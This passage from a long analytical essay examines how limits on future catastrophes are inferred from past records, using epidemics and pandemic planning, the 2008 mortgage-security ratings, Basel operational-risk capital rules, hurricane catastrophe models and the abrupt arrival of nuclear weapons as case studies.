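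Analysts can at least scale past death tolls to today's population. The Black Death killed about 35% of humanity, which would now be 2.7 billion people, and the plague of Justinian's toll would be 2.2 billion. The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed perhaps 58.5 million, equivalent to 194 million today. Scaling raises the two plagues' share of all deaths on the list from 57% to 81%. By Cirillo and Taleb's figures, no epidemic since 1500 has killed more than about 2.5% of humanity.

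The 1918 influenza and HIV/AIDS rank third and fourth among epidemics by raw death count, but someone who looked only at the share of the population killed could reasonably conclude that the worst epidemics are in the past. Adjusting for population hardly changes the fitted exponent, which Corral put at 0.351 for the shares.

Dividing epidemic deaths by world population is questionable, as it is for war deaths. The plague of Athens killed about 88,000 people, or 13 million when scaled by world population, and Corral asks why one should not divide by the population of Greece instead. He adds that an epidemic need not grow in proportion to the population around it.

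### How the yearly risk has changed

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a more complete record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It left out later ones because vaccines and drugs had altered the course of many diseases. The study measured each epidemic's intensity, defined as deaths per year as a share of the world's population, and fitted a generalised Pareto curve with an α of about 0.71. It assumed this curve had stayed the same for four centuries but allowed the number of epidemics per year to change, since that had varied ninefold.

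The yearly chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza ranged from 0.27% to 1.9% over the period. It was about 1.1% in 1918, or once in 91 years. At the rate of new epidemics between 2000 and 2019, it was about 0.25%, or once in 400 years. The 95% interval of 332 to 489 years allows for errors in the old death tolls, but not for a change in the curve since 1945. The estimate therefore combines the modern frequency of outbreaks with pre-1945 medicine. If environmental change tripled the rate at which new diseases emerge, which Marani and colleagues consider plausible, the interval between such epidemics would fall to 127 years.

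For Covid-19 they assumed 2.5 million deaths a year, based on reported deaths, and estimated that an epidemic at least that intense happens about once in 59 years. But reported deaths were far too low. The World Health Organization (WHO) estimated 14.8 million excess deaths (deaths above the number expected without the pandemic) in 2020 and 2021. That makes Covid-19 nearly three times as intense as they assumed. The same curve then implies about one such epidemic in 120 years, so the choice of death count alone can double the estimated interval.

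In an earlier conference abstract, Marani and colleagues estimated that a pandemic killing most of humanity should recur in less than 12,000 years on average. This estimate requires extending the curve to nearly a hundred times the intensity of the 1918 pandemic, the most extreme event in their data. This extrapolation is as fragile as the one from past wars to extinction.

Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, tried to fill the gaps in the record with simulations. Their model generated 100,000 versions of the coming year from data on how diseases jump from animals to people, how people travel and how well countries respond. They estimated a 2% to 3% annual chance of a respiratory pandemic at least as deadly as Covid-19, which they counted as 6.5 million reported deaths, and a 0.6% annual chance of one with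 100 million deaths. Outbreaks with more than 50 million deaths made up only 1.4% of those simulated but caused 68% of all deaths.

Before Covid-19, *Pandemic risk* (Fan, Jamison and Summers, 2017) estimated that influenza pandemics would kill an average of 720,000 people a year. Madhav and colleagues put the average at 1.6 million for influenza alone and 2.5 million with coronaviruses included.

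The historical record is a rough check on the simulations, which imply a 4.2% yearly chance of a respiratory pandemic with at least 10 million deaths. At that rate, we would expect five or six such pandemics since 1889, but there have been two, in 1918 and 2020. The difference could be luck, or the risk could have risen, as Madhav and colleagues believe. Their confidence intervals do not help to decide between these explanations, because they cover only random variation between simulated years and not mistakes in the model.

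### Planning for another SARS

Two new coronaviruses caused serious outbreaks in the years before Covid-19. SARS infected 8,096 people in 2002 and 2003 and killed 774. Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS) infected 2,102 people between 2012 and 2017 and killed 733.

British officials used these outbreaks to plan for a new infectious disease. In one risk assessment, they expected at most 200 deaths and 2,000 casualties in the country, with a fatality rate of up to 10% taken from SARS (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). In another, they described the worst case as a coronavirus that spread like SARS or like MERS in South Korea in 2015 (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2024). They knew this might be wrong, and warned in the same assessment that "a wider outbreak is possible" (UK Covid-19 Inquiry, 2023).

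According to The Independent's *Government’s ‘fatal strategic flaws’ in Covid planning led to avoidable deaths*, the United Kingdom had recorded more than 235,000 deaths involving Covid-19 by the end of 2023. That is almost 1,200 times the planners' maximum.

The planners' main mistake was to use contained outbreaks as the reference class for a disease that might not be contained. Two cases are very little evidence, because even if 78% of new coronaviruses caused pandemics, there would be a 5% chance that the first two did not. The planners also treated a limit on how often containment fails as a limit on how many people would die if it did.

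SARS stayed small because patients were most infectious when they were visibly ill, so hospitals could find and isolate them. People with Covid-19 often infected others before they had symptoms. By the end of 2022, there had been 660 million reported cases of Covid-19, about 80,000 times as many as for SARS. About 1% of these patients died, compared with almost 10% for SARS, yet Covid-19 had killed more than 8,000 times as many people. The Herald's *How well prepared was the UK to cope with a pandemic?* reports that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry called the use of SARS as a template "a significant error", because it implied that only influenza could spread widely enough to cause a pandemic.

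A separate mistake was to use too short a record. A list of respiratory epidemics that starts in 2003 omits the 1918 influenza, which every planner knew about, and the pandemic of 1889. A table in the Inquiry's *Module 1* report (Hallett, 2024) puts the 1889 pandemic's toll at about a million deaths worldwide and 132,000 in the United Kingdom, and lists its cause as either influenza or a coronavirus. In the 130 years that followed, influenza pandemics in 1918, 1957 and 1968 each killed at least a million people. Three in 130 years is a base rate of about 2.3% a year for a respiratory pandemic of that size, which anyone could have calculated in 2019.

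*Multiple Outlier Detection in Samples with Exponential & Pareto Tails* (2015) shows how a short record can make the tail of a fitted curve too thin. For outbreaks between 1960 and 2015 with more than 300 deaths, the tail exponent α was about 1.05. On that curve, only one such outbreak in 5,000 would kill more than a million people, or about one every 1,700 years at the recorded rate of three outbreaks a year. Extending the record back to 1900 added only 16 outbreaks with more than 50 deaths, but they made the tail much heavier. The database also left out most pandemics, so a poor reference class compounded the problem of the short record.

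British officials had a separate plan for pandemic influenza, in which they treated widespread deaths as inevitable. They knew the longer record of epidemics but did not apply it to coronaviruses. They needed to ask what had kept the SARS and MERS outbreaks small, and whether the next virus would share that feature. A longer list of contained outbreaks would not have helped them.

### What people inferred in early 2020

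As the virus spread, politicians drew on even less suitable precedents. On 9 March 2020, President Trump compared the 22 American deaths so far with the 37,000 that influenza had caused the year before. The American toll from the new virus passed 37,000 within six weeks. Seasonal influenza has a fairly stable yearly toll, but deaths in a new epidemic can double every few days, so an early count is little help in predicting the final one.

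Researchers face the same difficulty with unfinished epidemics. Cirillo and Taleb's list, completed in April 2020, gives Covid-19 a toll of 133,500, less than half its figure for the 2009 influenza. They noted that the pandemic was still under way. With the WHO's estimate of deaths in the first two years, Covid-19 would rank sixth on the list.

Some people had drawn more cautious conclusions. In 2006, after SARS, the organisation that drafts standard American insurance policies introduced an exclusion for losses from viruses, and many businesses found in 2020 that they had no cover. In January 2020, Joseph Norman, Yaneer Bar-Yam and Taleb called for early limits on travel. They argued that the virus could spread faster than older outbreaks suggested because the world had become more connected.

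### The warning of 2009

The 2009 influenza pandemic shows the opposite error. In July 2009, British officials published a worst case of 65,000 deaths in the UK, and an official review later counted 457. Estimates on Cirillo and Taleb's list range from 152,000 to 575,000 deaths worldwide. The 1918 and 2009 viruses were both H1N1, but the 1918 pandemic killed more than 400 times as many people, adjusted for population. A reference class as narrow as "H1N1 pandemics" can therefore include both a catastrophe and a fairly mild epidemic.

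Officials can be right to publish a worst case that never happens, because it is not a forecast. If there was a 2% chance of 65,000 deaths, preparing for them may have been sensible. But officials published a single figure without a probability, so the public could not judge whether it was. The figure also made the later warnings about Covid-19 easier to dismiss.

The planners who relied on SARS and those who feared another 1918 both used one precedent to represent the whole loss distribution. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *About this module* recommends replacing single worst cases with a wider range of scenarios. In 2026, the first assessment of health security risks by UKHSA, Britain's health security agency, found that respiratory infections with pandemic potential remain the greatest risk to the country.

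### Engineered pathogens

Historical epidemics provide very little evidence about pathogens designed to cause harm, because the record contains almost none. Cirillo and Taleb, like Marani and colleagues, fitted curves to epidemics that were essentially all natural, so the curves describe what evolution and chance have produced. Madhav and colleagues explicitly exclude deliberate and accidental releases, which is partly why they regard their estimates as a lower bound.

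The zero-count bound is no substitute, because nobody knows how many serious attempts to start a pandemic there have been. The number is probably small, and past attempts would not have used the tools available now.

Estimates of this risk therefore come from judgement. *Four New Horsemen of an Apocalypse?* cites an informal survey at a 2008 conference in Oxford on global catastrophic risk. The participants' median estimates of the chance that a pandemic would kill more than a billion people before 2100 were 5% for a natural pandemic and 10% for an engineered one. Their median estimates for human extinction were 0.05% and 2%. The philosopher Toby Ord also put the existential risk from engineered pandemics over the next century at about 3%, roughly 300 times his figure for natural ones.

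The record of natural epidemics cannot confirm or refute these numbers. A long record can help bound the risk from natural pathogens if it includes the outbreaks that escaped control. Extending that bound to engineered pathogens would require separate evidence that their designers face the same limits on transmission and lethality as evolution does.

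## Bank and insurance models that trusted past losses

Banks and insurers stake money on limits they infer from past losses, and a wrong limit can bankrupt them. The limits used for American mortgage securities before 2008 and for Florida hurricane insurance before 1992 both failed. For more than a decade, international banking rules also relied on a limit for losses from fraud and lawsuits, though banks had too little data to estimate it.

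A limit on future losses estimated from past losses can be wrong for three reasons. The record may be too short to include a rare event, the process behind the losses may have changed, or analysts may have treated correlated losses as independent. A longer record helps with rare events, but it can make the estimate worse when the process has changed, because more of the data are then out of date.

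### Mortgage securities before 2008

In the years before 2008, American banks bundled thousands of mortgages into pools and sold claims on the borrowers' payments. They divided each pool into layers called tranches. If borrowers defaulted, the owners of the lowest tranche lost money first, and the owners of the top tranche lost money only after everyone below them had lost their whole investment. Rating agencies graded each tranche, with AAA as the safest grade. Many investors could buy only highly rated securities, so banks needed good ratings to sell to them.

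US house prices had not fallen sharply nationwide since the Great Depression. *The Credit Crisis as a Problem in the Sociology of Knowledge* (MacKenzie 2011) reports that people in the market often cited this as evidence that mortgage-backed securities were safe. Prices had fallen sharply only in particular regions, so a pool of mortgages from many states seemed well protected.

This was a zero-count bound, and a weak one. By the 3/*n* rule, about 70 years without a national slump puts the yearly chance of one below roughly 4%, or 12% over three years. The record also gave no limit on how many borrowers would default in a slump. Yet the rating agency Standard & Poor's (S&P) assumed default rates far below 1%. MacKenzie compares its assumptions with what happened to subprime securities, which were backed by loans to riskier borrowers, issued from 2005 to 2007:

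| Rating | Assumed chance of default within three years | Share in default by July 2009 | Actual rate as a multiple of the assumed one |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 0.008% | 0.10% | 12.5 |
| AA | 0.042% | 8.16% | 194 |
| A | 0.088% | 29.21% | 332 |
| BBB | 0.488% | 56.10% | 115 |
| BBB− | 0.881% | 66.67% | 76 |

The comparison is slightly rough because some of these securities were more than three years old by July 2009 and others were younger, but these age differences cannot explain errors of a hundredfold or more.

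Moody's, another large agency, simulated how each pool of mortgages would perform under many combinations of interest rates, unemployment and house prices. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (FCIC), the official US inquiry into the crisis, found that house prices rose on average across these scenarios and that the model put little weight on a sharp national fall. Moody's did not increase that weight even when prices reached unprecedented levels. Its staff knew that the data were thin. Roger Stein, one of its managers, said that "the model has to contemplate events for which there is no data". As a precaution, analysts multiplied the worst simulated case to make it more severe. But the result is still too mild if the simulations hardly include a national slump.

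Lending had also changed. Specialist investors used to buy the BBB tranches of mortgage pools, and had up to a week to examine the loans first. By 2005 and 2006, about 90% of new subprime BBB tranches went to managers who were repackaging them into other securities. These managers often had less than a day to examine the loans, and had to buy something to earn their fees. Lenders could therefore sell poor loans easily and had less reason to check whether borrowers could repay. MacKenzie cites three studies which found that selling loans on in this way weakened those checks. The default records came largely from borrowers who had passed stricter checks. According to the FCIC, Moody's did not allow enough for this decline in standards, and a former managing director recalled that a senior committee on such securities never discussed it.

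### How independence hid the largest losses

Mortgage pools with the same average default rate can carry very different risks for the owners of a top tranche. Suppose a pool contains 100 mortgages, each with a 5% chance of default. If the defaults are independent, the chance of 20 or more is about one in ten million. Now suppose there is a 10% chance of a slump, and that each borrower's chance of default is 23% in a slump and 3% otherwise. The average is still 5%, but the chance of 20 or more defaults is now about 8%.

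Banks made this problem worse by repeating the packaging. They gathered BBB tranches from many mortgage pools into a new pool, called a collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and divided that into tranches too. The agencies rated most of the new tranches AAA, although everything in the pool was BBB. Those ratings depended on the BBB tranches failing independently, so that few would fail at once. But each BBB tranche came from a pool that already contained mortgages from all over the country, so the agencies were in effect counting the benefit of diversification twice. Local troubles had largely averaged out in the original pools, and the main remaining danger was a national slump, which would hit every tranche.

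In the agencies' models, a correlation between 0 and 1 described how strongly the securities depended on common causes. S&P used 0.3 for securities backed by the same type of loan, and Moody's used a similar figure. One of MacKenzie's interviewees said that CDOs made from BBB tranches would not have been profitable at 0.5. A value of 0.3 looked cautious at the time because losses on pairs of mortgage pools from 1995 to 2002 had an average correlation of only 0.06. But those years included no national slump, so the data could not show how the pools would behave in one.

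Around 2006, some CDO specialists at one of the rating agencies modelled the underlying mortgages out of curiosity. They found a correlation of about 0.8 between BBB tranches, and they needed no new loss data to find it. They never wrote up the result, because they considered their method crude and another group was responsible for rating these CDOs.

The agencies already used such models for CDOs made from tranches of other corporate CDOs, because a single department handled both layers. Analysts there merged the underlying company debts into one pool and assessed it directly. That made these deals less attractive to banks, and the market for them stayed much smaller.

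Even investors who expected trouble trusted the top tranches. A group of traders at Morgan Stanley bet against BBB mortgage tranches but also took on the risk of the safest CDO tranches, and the trade lost about $9 billion. More than 80% of the mortgage-based CDOs issued in 2007 defaulted. In October 2008, the International Monetary Fund estimated the losses on such CDOs at $290 billion, the largest category in its total of $1.4 trillion.

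Bad incentives also contributed, since issuers paid for the ratings and could favour the more lenient agencies. Griffin and Tang, in *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?*, examined 916 CDOs and found that the direct output of one agency's model was more accurate than the ratings the CDOs received, so the agencies' adjustments had made a poor estimate worse. But incentives were only part of the explanation. MacKenzie notes that the part of a typical subprime security rated below AAA shrank from about 24% to 19% between 2005 and 2007, a small change compared with default rates up to 300 times higher than expected.

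Longer records of house prices would have included the Depression, but they could not have shown how borrowers whose incomes had not been checked would behave in another depression. It was more useful to model the shared cause of losses directly. US regulators now make large banks calculate what they would lose in a hypothetical severe recession with falling house prices, whether or not recent data include one.

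### The "25-standard deviation" days of August 2007

By August 2007, a large hedge fund run by the bank Goldman Sachs had lost 27% of its value since January. The bank's chief financial officer, David Viniar, said it was seeing "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row". A standard deviation measures how much daily results usually vary.

Dowd, Cotter and colleagues (2008), in *How Unlucky is 25-Sigma?*, calculated how rare such days would be if daily results followed a normal distribution, or bell curve. A loss of at least two standard deviations would happen on one trading day in 44, a loss of at least five about once in 14,000 years, and a loss of at least 25 about once in 10^135 years. Commentators had suggested once in 100,000 years for a 25-standard-deviation loss, which is far too often under a normal distribution.

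A loss that should almost never happen according to a bank's model is much better evidence that the model is wrong than that the bank was unlucky. Taleb makes this point about Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that collapsed in 1998. At least two of its partners called their loss a ten-standard-deviation event. Taleb compares them to someone measuring a table with a ruler of unknown quality, since a strange result may reveal more about the ruler than the table.

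Bayes' rule, the formula for updating probabilities, shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose an analyst is 99.9999% sure that losses follow a normal curve and gives the remaining one in a million to a heavy-tailed curve with α = 3, here Student's t distribution, a common choice for share prices. A loss of at least ten standard deviations has a probability of about one in 10^23 on the normal curve and one in 4,800 on the heavy-tailed one. After a single such loss, the analyst should think the normal curve has less than a one in 20 trillion chance of being correct.

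On the heavy-tailed curve in this example, a loss of 25 standard deviations happens about once in 300 years. The decimal point in its probability sits more than 130 places further right than on the normal curve. Dowd and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they argue in a footnote that a heavier tail would not make the bank's explanation plausible, because a probability this small would still be tiny if the decimal point moved a hundred places.

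The heavy tail still cannot explain several such days in a row. If the days were independent, two in a row would happen about once in 22 million years. The usual explanation is that many funds held similar shares that August, so when some sold quickly, prices moved against the rest. Viniar's standard deviation came from a calmer market, whose record did not include losses with this shared cause.

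### A limit for the thousand-year loss

International banking rules required an even longer extrapolation. Under Basel II, which regulators agreed in 2004, banks had to hold capital against **operational risk**, the risk of loss from outside events or from failures by staff, procedures or computer systems. Examples include fraud by a trader and a fine for misleading customers. Banks that used their own models had to hold enough capital to cover losses in all but the worst year in a thousand (the 99.9th percentile of yearly losses).

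Most of these banks used the **loss distribution approach**, which works as follows:

1. The bank sorts its past losses by type of business and type of event. The Basel rules list eight types of business and seven types of event.
2. For each group, it estimates the average number of losses per year. It usually assumes that losses arrive independently and at a constant average rate.
3. It fits a curve, such as a log-normal, to the sizes of the losses in each group.
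4. It simulates a year by drawing a random number of losses for each group and a random size for each loss, then adding them up. It repeats this many thousands of times, with some assumed correlation between the groups.
5. It finds the total that only one simulated year in a thousand exceeds, and holds that much capital.

The answer depends mostly on the curve for loss sizes, because a single enormous loss usually dominates the worst simulated years. *Should the advanced measurement approach be replaced with the standardized measurement approach* (Peters, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2016) simulates a bank that has many small losses each year and about ten from a log-normal curve with a long tail. A parameter σ controls how slowly that tail falls. Raising σ from 2.5 to 2.8 increases the amount the bank needs for a thousand-year loss from €14.6 billion to €42 billion, while the average yearly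 loss rises only from €769 million to €1.1 billion.

Ten years of data would contain about 100 losses from that curve. With so few, the standard error of σ is about 0.18, so the bank could not reliably tell a σ of 2.5 from one of 2.8. *Bank Capital for Operational Risk* (Ames, Schuermann and Scott, 2015) describes a real example from an American bank, where log-normal curves that fitted one group of losses almost equally well implied capital of $500 million, $1 billion or $5 billion.

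In *Challenges and pitfalls in measuring operational risk from loss data* (2009), Cope, Mignola and colleagues examined whether the available data could support the 99.9% standard. They found many of the problems "insurmountable" and proposed changing the rules. The basic difficulty is that a bank with ten years of data has to estimate a loss about a hundred times rarer than the worst it would expect to have seen, and it can only do so by extrapolating along an assumed curve.

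Larsen (2015), in *Operational Risk Models and Maximum Likelihood Estimation Error for Small Sample-Sizes*, tested several curves on real loss data and found that some needed far more losses than others to give a stable answer. A flexible curve can match more shapes, but its estimates for extreme losses are especially unstable. Larsen also notes that national regulators had begun to ask for separate models of local subsidiaries, which left even fewer large losses for each model.

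### More data from other banks

Banks tried to fill the gap by sharing their records. By 2015, a group called ORX had collected about 350,000 losses of more than €20,000 each from 65 banks. This gave analysts many more large losses to study, but the records still covered only the years since 2002. They also came from banks with different businesses. A bank that had no role in setting the LIBOR interest rate could have its required capital rise because other banks had paid fines for rigging it. ORX removes identifying details, so the bank could not easily show that those losses were irrelevant.

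The models also wrongly assumed that losses were independent. Ames and colleagues point out that careless mortgage lending before 2008 led to a long series of related lawsuits, which the models treated as unrelated events. Fines and penalties from American regulators on financial firms rose from $31.3 billion in 2012 to $61.7 billion in 2014. Data from before the crisis would have given a model little sign of this.

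Even a record that included a disaster could mislead. After a huge loss, banks usually tighten their controls, so a repeat may become less likely. The models still raised the bank's required capital, because the new loss made extreme losses look more likely. Ames and colleagues complain that required capital could only go up, which gave banks little reward for becoming safer. But regulators had reason to be wary when banks claimed to have improved, since a bank would save money each time regulators accepted such a claim.

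### The end of banks' own models

In March 2016 the Basel Committee's *Standardised Measurement Approach for operational risk* proposed abolishing banks' own models for these losses. The committee, which sets international banking standards, said the models were too complex and too different from one another for anyone to compare their results. It adopted a revised version of the plan in December 2017.

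The 2016 proposal replaced the simulations with a formula. The bank's income and expenses determine a base amount, *B*. A second amount, *L*, depends on its operational losses over the previous ten years. *L* is seven times the average yearly loss, plus seven times the part of that average that comes from losses above €10 million, plus five times the part from losses above €100 million. For all but the smallest banks, the required capital in millions of euros is:

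110 + (*B* − 110) × ln(*e* − 1 + *L*/*B*)

When *L* equals *B*, the logarithm is 1 and the bank holds exactly *B*. If *B* is €4 billion, a bank with no losses in ten years would still have to hold about €2.2 billion, and one whose *L* was twice *B* would have to hold about €5.2 billion. The formula still uses past losses, but it limits how much a decade without them can reduce the requirement, and it is not meant to estimate the thousand-year loss.

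Three of the four researchers who had criticised the old standard in 2009 also opposed the replacement. In *Comments on the BCBS proposal for a New Standardized Approach*, Mignola, Ugoccioni and Cope (2016) calculated that the capital required of two banks of similar size would differ by at most 50%, even if one had the safest possible pattern of losses and the other the most dangerous. Under models like the old ones, it would differ more than thirtyfold. In the paper's simulations, the new capital requirement was enough to cover anything from a one-in-100-year loss to a one-in-a-million-year loss, depending on the bank.

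Mignola and colleagues also found that the formula gave more variable results than a simple internal model. Their test was biased towards the internal model, because they generated the losses from a log-normal curve and then fitted a log-normal curve to them, whereas a real bank does not know which curve is right. Their objection that the formula barely distinguishes safe banks from dangerous ones is stronger, because it follows from the formula itself.

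Peters and colleagues complained of nearly the opposite, that the formula was too unstable. In their simulations, a bank's required capital could more than double from one year to the next even though its risks had not changed. But the large bank they simulated would be very unusual, because it lost an average of at least €769 million a year with a business indicator (the formula's measure of size) of only €2 billion. Mignola and colleagues calculated that doubling *L* raises the requirement by at most a third, so *L* would have to grow at least fivefold for the requirement to double.

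Peters and colleagues wanted regulators to keep the internal models but standardise how banks built them. They argued that no single formula can suit all banks, because the distribution of losses differs between countries and businesses. This is reasonable, but while standard methods would make the results easier to compare, the models would still rely on a ten-year record.

Ames and colleagues had suggested a compromise in which banks would estimate a less extreme loss, such as the worst in 20 years, and regulators would multiply it by a fixed factor. The factor would still be partly a guess. But banks would use statistics only where they had some relevant data, and everyone could see how much of the final figure came from the regulators' judgement.

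The final rules let national regulators leave a bank's own past losses out of the calculation, and the European Union has chosen to do so.

### Hurricane Andrew and simulated storms

Florida's insurers also had little data on extreme events, but they had a better way to deal with the problem. Hurricane Andrew struck south of Miami on 24 August 1992 and caused about $15.5 billion in insured losses, nearly four times the hurricane record Hugo had set three years earlier. Around ten insurers failed.

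Insurers had generally based the price of hurricane cover on claims from the previous few decades. No major hurricane had hit south-east Florida since 1965, so recent claims were low. If a storm like Andrew strikes an area once in 50 years on average, a 30-year record has a 55% chance of not containing one.

A longer record of claims would have helped less than it seems, because old claims would have greatly understated the cost of the next hurricane even if the storms themselves had not changed. A great hurricane had struck Miami in 1926, but the city was much smaller then. Florida's population grew from 6.8 million in 1970 to 12.9 million in 1990, and many of the new homes stood near the coast.

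The losses were also correlated, so reserves that easily covered ordinary claims for fires and burst pipes were far too small for a hurricane.

Catastrophe models deal with these problems by treating the storm and the property separately. Modellers use more than a century of weather records to estimate how often hurricanes arrive, where they come ashore and how strong they are. They then simulate many thousands of years of storms and calculate the wind speed at each insured address. Engineers estimate how much damage a given wind does to each type of building. The modellers add up the damage to get the insurer's total loss from each storm, then use all the simulated years to estimate the probability that losses will exceed any given amount.

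This makes the 1926 hurricane useful again, because a modeller can simulate the same storm hitting today's Miami. The method also accounts for correlated losses directly, since a single simulated storm hits all the houses in its path. The insurer can then see whether it has too many policies in one place, and can buy reinsurance (insurance for insurers) or sell fewer policies there.

Such models existed before Andrew, but most insurers did not rely on them. On the day the storm struck, the modelling firm AIR told its clients that insured losses could exceed $13 billion. Insurers widely adopted the models after the storm, and in 1995 Florida created a commission to review them.

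Insurers' models still rely on past storms to estimate how often new ones will come, and a warming climate can make those estimates out of date. The models can also leave out an important cause of damage. Those in use in 2005 largely ignored the kind of flooding that followed when levees failed in New Orleans during Hurricane Katrina.

Insurers can justify a limit on hurricane losses much better than banks could justify one on operational losses. Insurers can list the houses they cover, and engineers can test how roofs hold up in high winds without waiting for a hurricane. A bound based on past events is more trustworthy when analysts can measure what is exposed today and how much damage the hazard would do to it.

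## New weapons: forecasts that fell short and forecasts that overshot

Insurers can still use losses from a 1926 hurricane because wind damages roofs in the same way today. A new weapon may make past losses a poor guide by doing harm through a mechanism that no earlier weapon used. Governments have often forecast the effects of new weapons, and historians can compare those forecasts with what happened. Precedent failed completely for the atomic bomb. But British officials, who expected bombing to kill 600,000 people within two months, would have made a better forecast by relying on a broader record.

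### From chemical to nuclear explosives

Explosives improved very slowly before 1945. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace 2020), a survey for the research group AI Impacts, reports that they went from about half the strength of TNT, weight for weight, to about twice its strength over roughly a thousand years. That is one doubling every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as strong as TNT. At the earlier rate, reaching that strength would have taken another eleven doublings, or more than 5,000 years. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* fits the trend more carefully and puts the jump at about 7,000 years of earlier progress. By 1960 the best bombs were 5 million times as strong as TNT (Grace 2015, *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*).

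The energy of a single bomb rose just as abruptly. President Truman said in his announcement of the Hiroshima bombing, reproduced by the National Constitution Center, that the bomb had more than 2,000 times the blast of the British Grand Slam, the largest bomb used until then.

| Bomb | Year | Energy in tons of TNT |
|---|---|---|
| Grand Slam | 1945 | about 10 |
| Hiroshima bomb | 1945 | 15,000 to 20,000 |
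| Ivy Mike, the first full hydrogen bomb test | 1952 | 10.4 million |
| Castle Bravo, the largest American test | 1954 | 15 million |
| Tsar Bomba, the largest Soviet test | 1961 | 50 million |

An analyst in 1944 could have fitted a curve to every bomb in history without learning that nuclear weapons were possible. All those bombs used chemical explosives, and no aircraft could carry one much larger than the Grand Slam bomb.

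Physicists could foresee the jump because they knew where the energy would come from. After the discovery of nuclear fission in 1938, they measured how much energy a uranium nucleus releases when it splits. A kilogram of uranium that split completely would release about as much energy as 17,000 tons of TNT. AI Impacts' *What's up with nuclear weapons?* notes that most physicists thought such weapons plausible from about 1939, before any government had spent much on them. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two physicists in Birmingham, told the British government that a five-kilogram uranium bomb would release as much energy as several thousand tons of dynamite. They greatly underestimated how much uranium a bomb needs, but they had the scale of the explosion roughly right.

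Precedent was a better guide to cost. AI Impacts estimates that, in 2014 dollars, a ton of TNT cost about $10,500 in 1920. It puts the same energy from an early atomic bomb at about $16,800, or $111,000 if development costs are spread over the first nine bombs. The comparison is rough because the TNT price excludes the other parts of a conventional bomb. Still, someone who tracked only explosive energy per dollar might have seen no jump in 1945, even though one aircraft could now destroy a city.

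Comparing bombs by energy also overstates the increase in harm. The area a blast flattens grows roughly as the two-thirds power of its energy, so a bomb with 1,000 times the energy flattens about 100 times the area.

### An error of theory at Castle Bravo

Predictions from physics can also be badly wrong. On 1 March 1954, American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. *Castle Bravo at 60* (Wellerstein, 2014) gives the predicted yield as 6 megatons (millions of tons of TNT) and the actual yield as 15. The designers had wrongly assumed that only one of the two forms of lithium in the fuel would react. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives the prediction as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives it as 5 to 6.

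Ivy Mike's 10.4 megatons would have been a better guess, but only by luck, since that device used a different fuel. Anyone who had predicted the yield of the first atomic bombs from the record of chemical bombs would have been wrong by far more than a factor of two and a half.

The designers had calculated a maximum as well as a best estimate, and the maximum was about right. *Castle Bravo Fifty Years of Legend and Lore* (Kunkle and Ristvet 2013) cites a message of 18 February 1954 telling the test's scientific leaders that the yield could be as high as 15 megatons. The message called this figure unexpected but instructed them to allow for it in safety planning. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already assumed an even higher limit when setting safe distances for aircraft. Kunkle and Ristvet think this may have saved lives. They worked for the laboratory and the defence agency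 responsible for such weapons, so they had some reason to defend the test, but the message is good evidence because it was written before the explosion.

The safety plans failed against fallout, which reached three atolls and overexposed about 665 islanders. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that this would have happened even at the predicted yield, because a 7-megaton test in the same series produced a cloud of similar size. Scientists had little warning from earlier Pacific tests of fallout on this scale. Wellerstein explains that they had mapped only the small part of the debris that travelled upwind. Most of Ivy Mike's fallout blew north over open sea, where nobody measured it, so the test looked much cleaner than it was.

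### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

During the Second World War, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei. If each reaction released enough heat to start more, the fusion might spread around the world. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes him raising this worry with Hans Bethe and other colleagues. They had no record to consult, because nobody had ever exploded such a bomb.

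They could still set a bound by comparing the rate at which fusing nuclei heat the air with the rate at which electrons in the hot air radiate energy away. If the loss exceeds the gain at every temperature, the reaction must die out. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote up the argument in a 1946 report, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose the most dangerous plausible value. For example, they assumed that any two nitrogen nuclei that touched would react. Even then, the losses were at least about 1.6 times the gains at every temperature. The ratio fell that low only at temperatures that no bomb then under consideration could produce in a large enough volume of air.

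According to a post on Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog, the report ends with a call for more work because the argument was complex and lacked "satisfactory experimental foundations". In October 1945 Teller had written that the risk was greater at the first test, when the physicists had to extrapolate further from known facts. Before an underwater test in 1946, the Nobel laureate Percy Bridgman objected that such arguments seemed a weak basis for running even the slightest risk of so great a catastrophe. In 1979 two scientists at the Livermore weapons laboratory ruled out igniting either the air or the sea. They found that igniting the oceans would take twenty times as much deuterium (heavy hydrogen) as they contain, and a bomb of 20 million megatons.

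A record of tests without ignition could never have given such a strong bound. By the 3/*n* rule, the roughly 500 atmospheric nuclear tests limit the chance of ignition only to about 0.6% per test.

Castle Bravo is still a reason for caution about such calculations, because its designers overlooked an important reaction and the people who studied ignition could have done the same. The ignition bound was more reliable than the Bravo prediction because it used worst-case values instead of best estimates, and it became more reliable as other scientists checked it over three decades. Few people had checked it by the first test in July 1945, and the chance of a mistake in the argument was probably the largest part of the risk then.

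### What the weapons could do and what they have done

A technology's **capacity for harm** is the largest loss it could cause, and its **realised harm** is the loss it has caused so far. For nuclear weapons, the first is far larger than the second. Another post on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog reports that estimates of total deaths at Hiroshima and Nagasaki cluster around two figures, 110,000 and 210,000. The historian Richard Overy estimates that bombing killed about 600,000 civilians in Europe between 1939 and 1945, and conventional raids on Japan killed roughly 200,000 more. Conventional bombs killed about four to seven times as many people in that war as atomic bombs did, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since.

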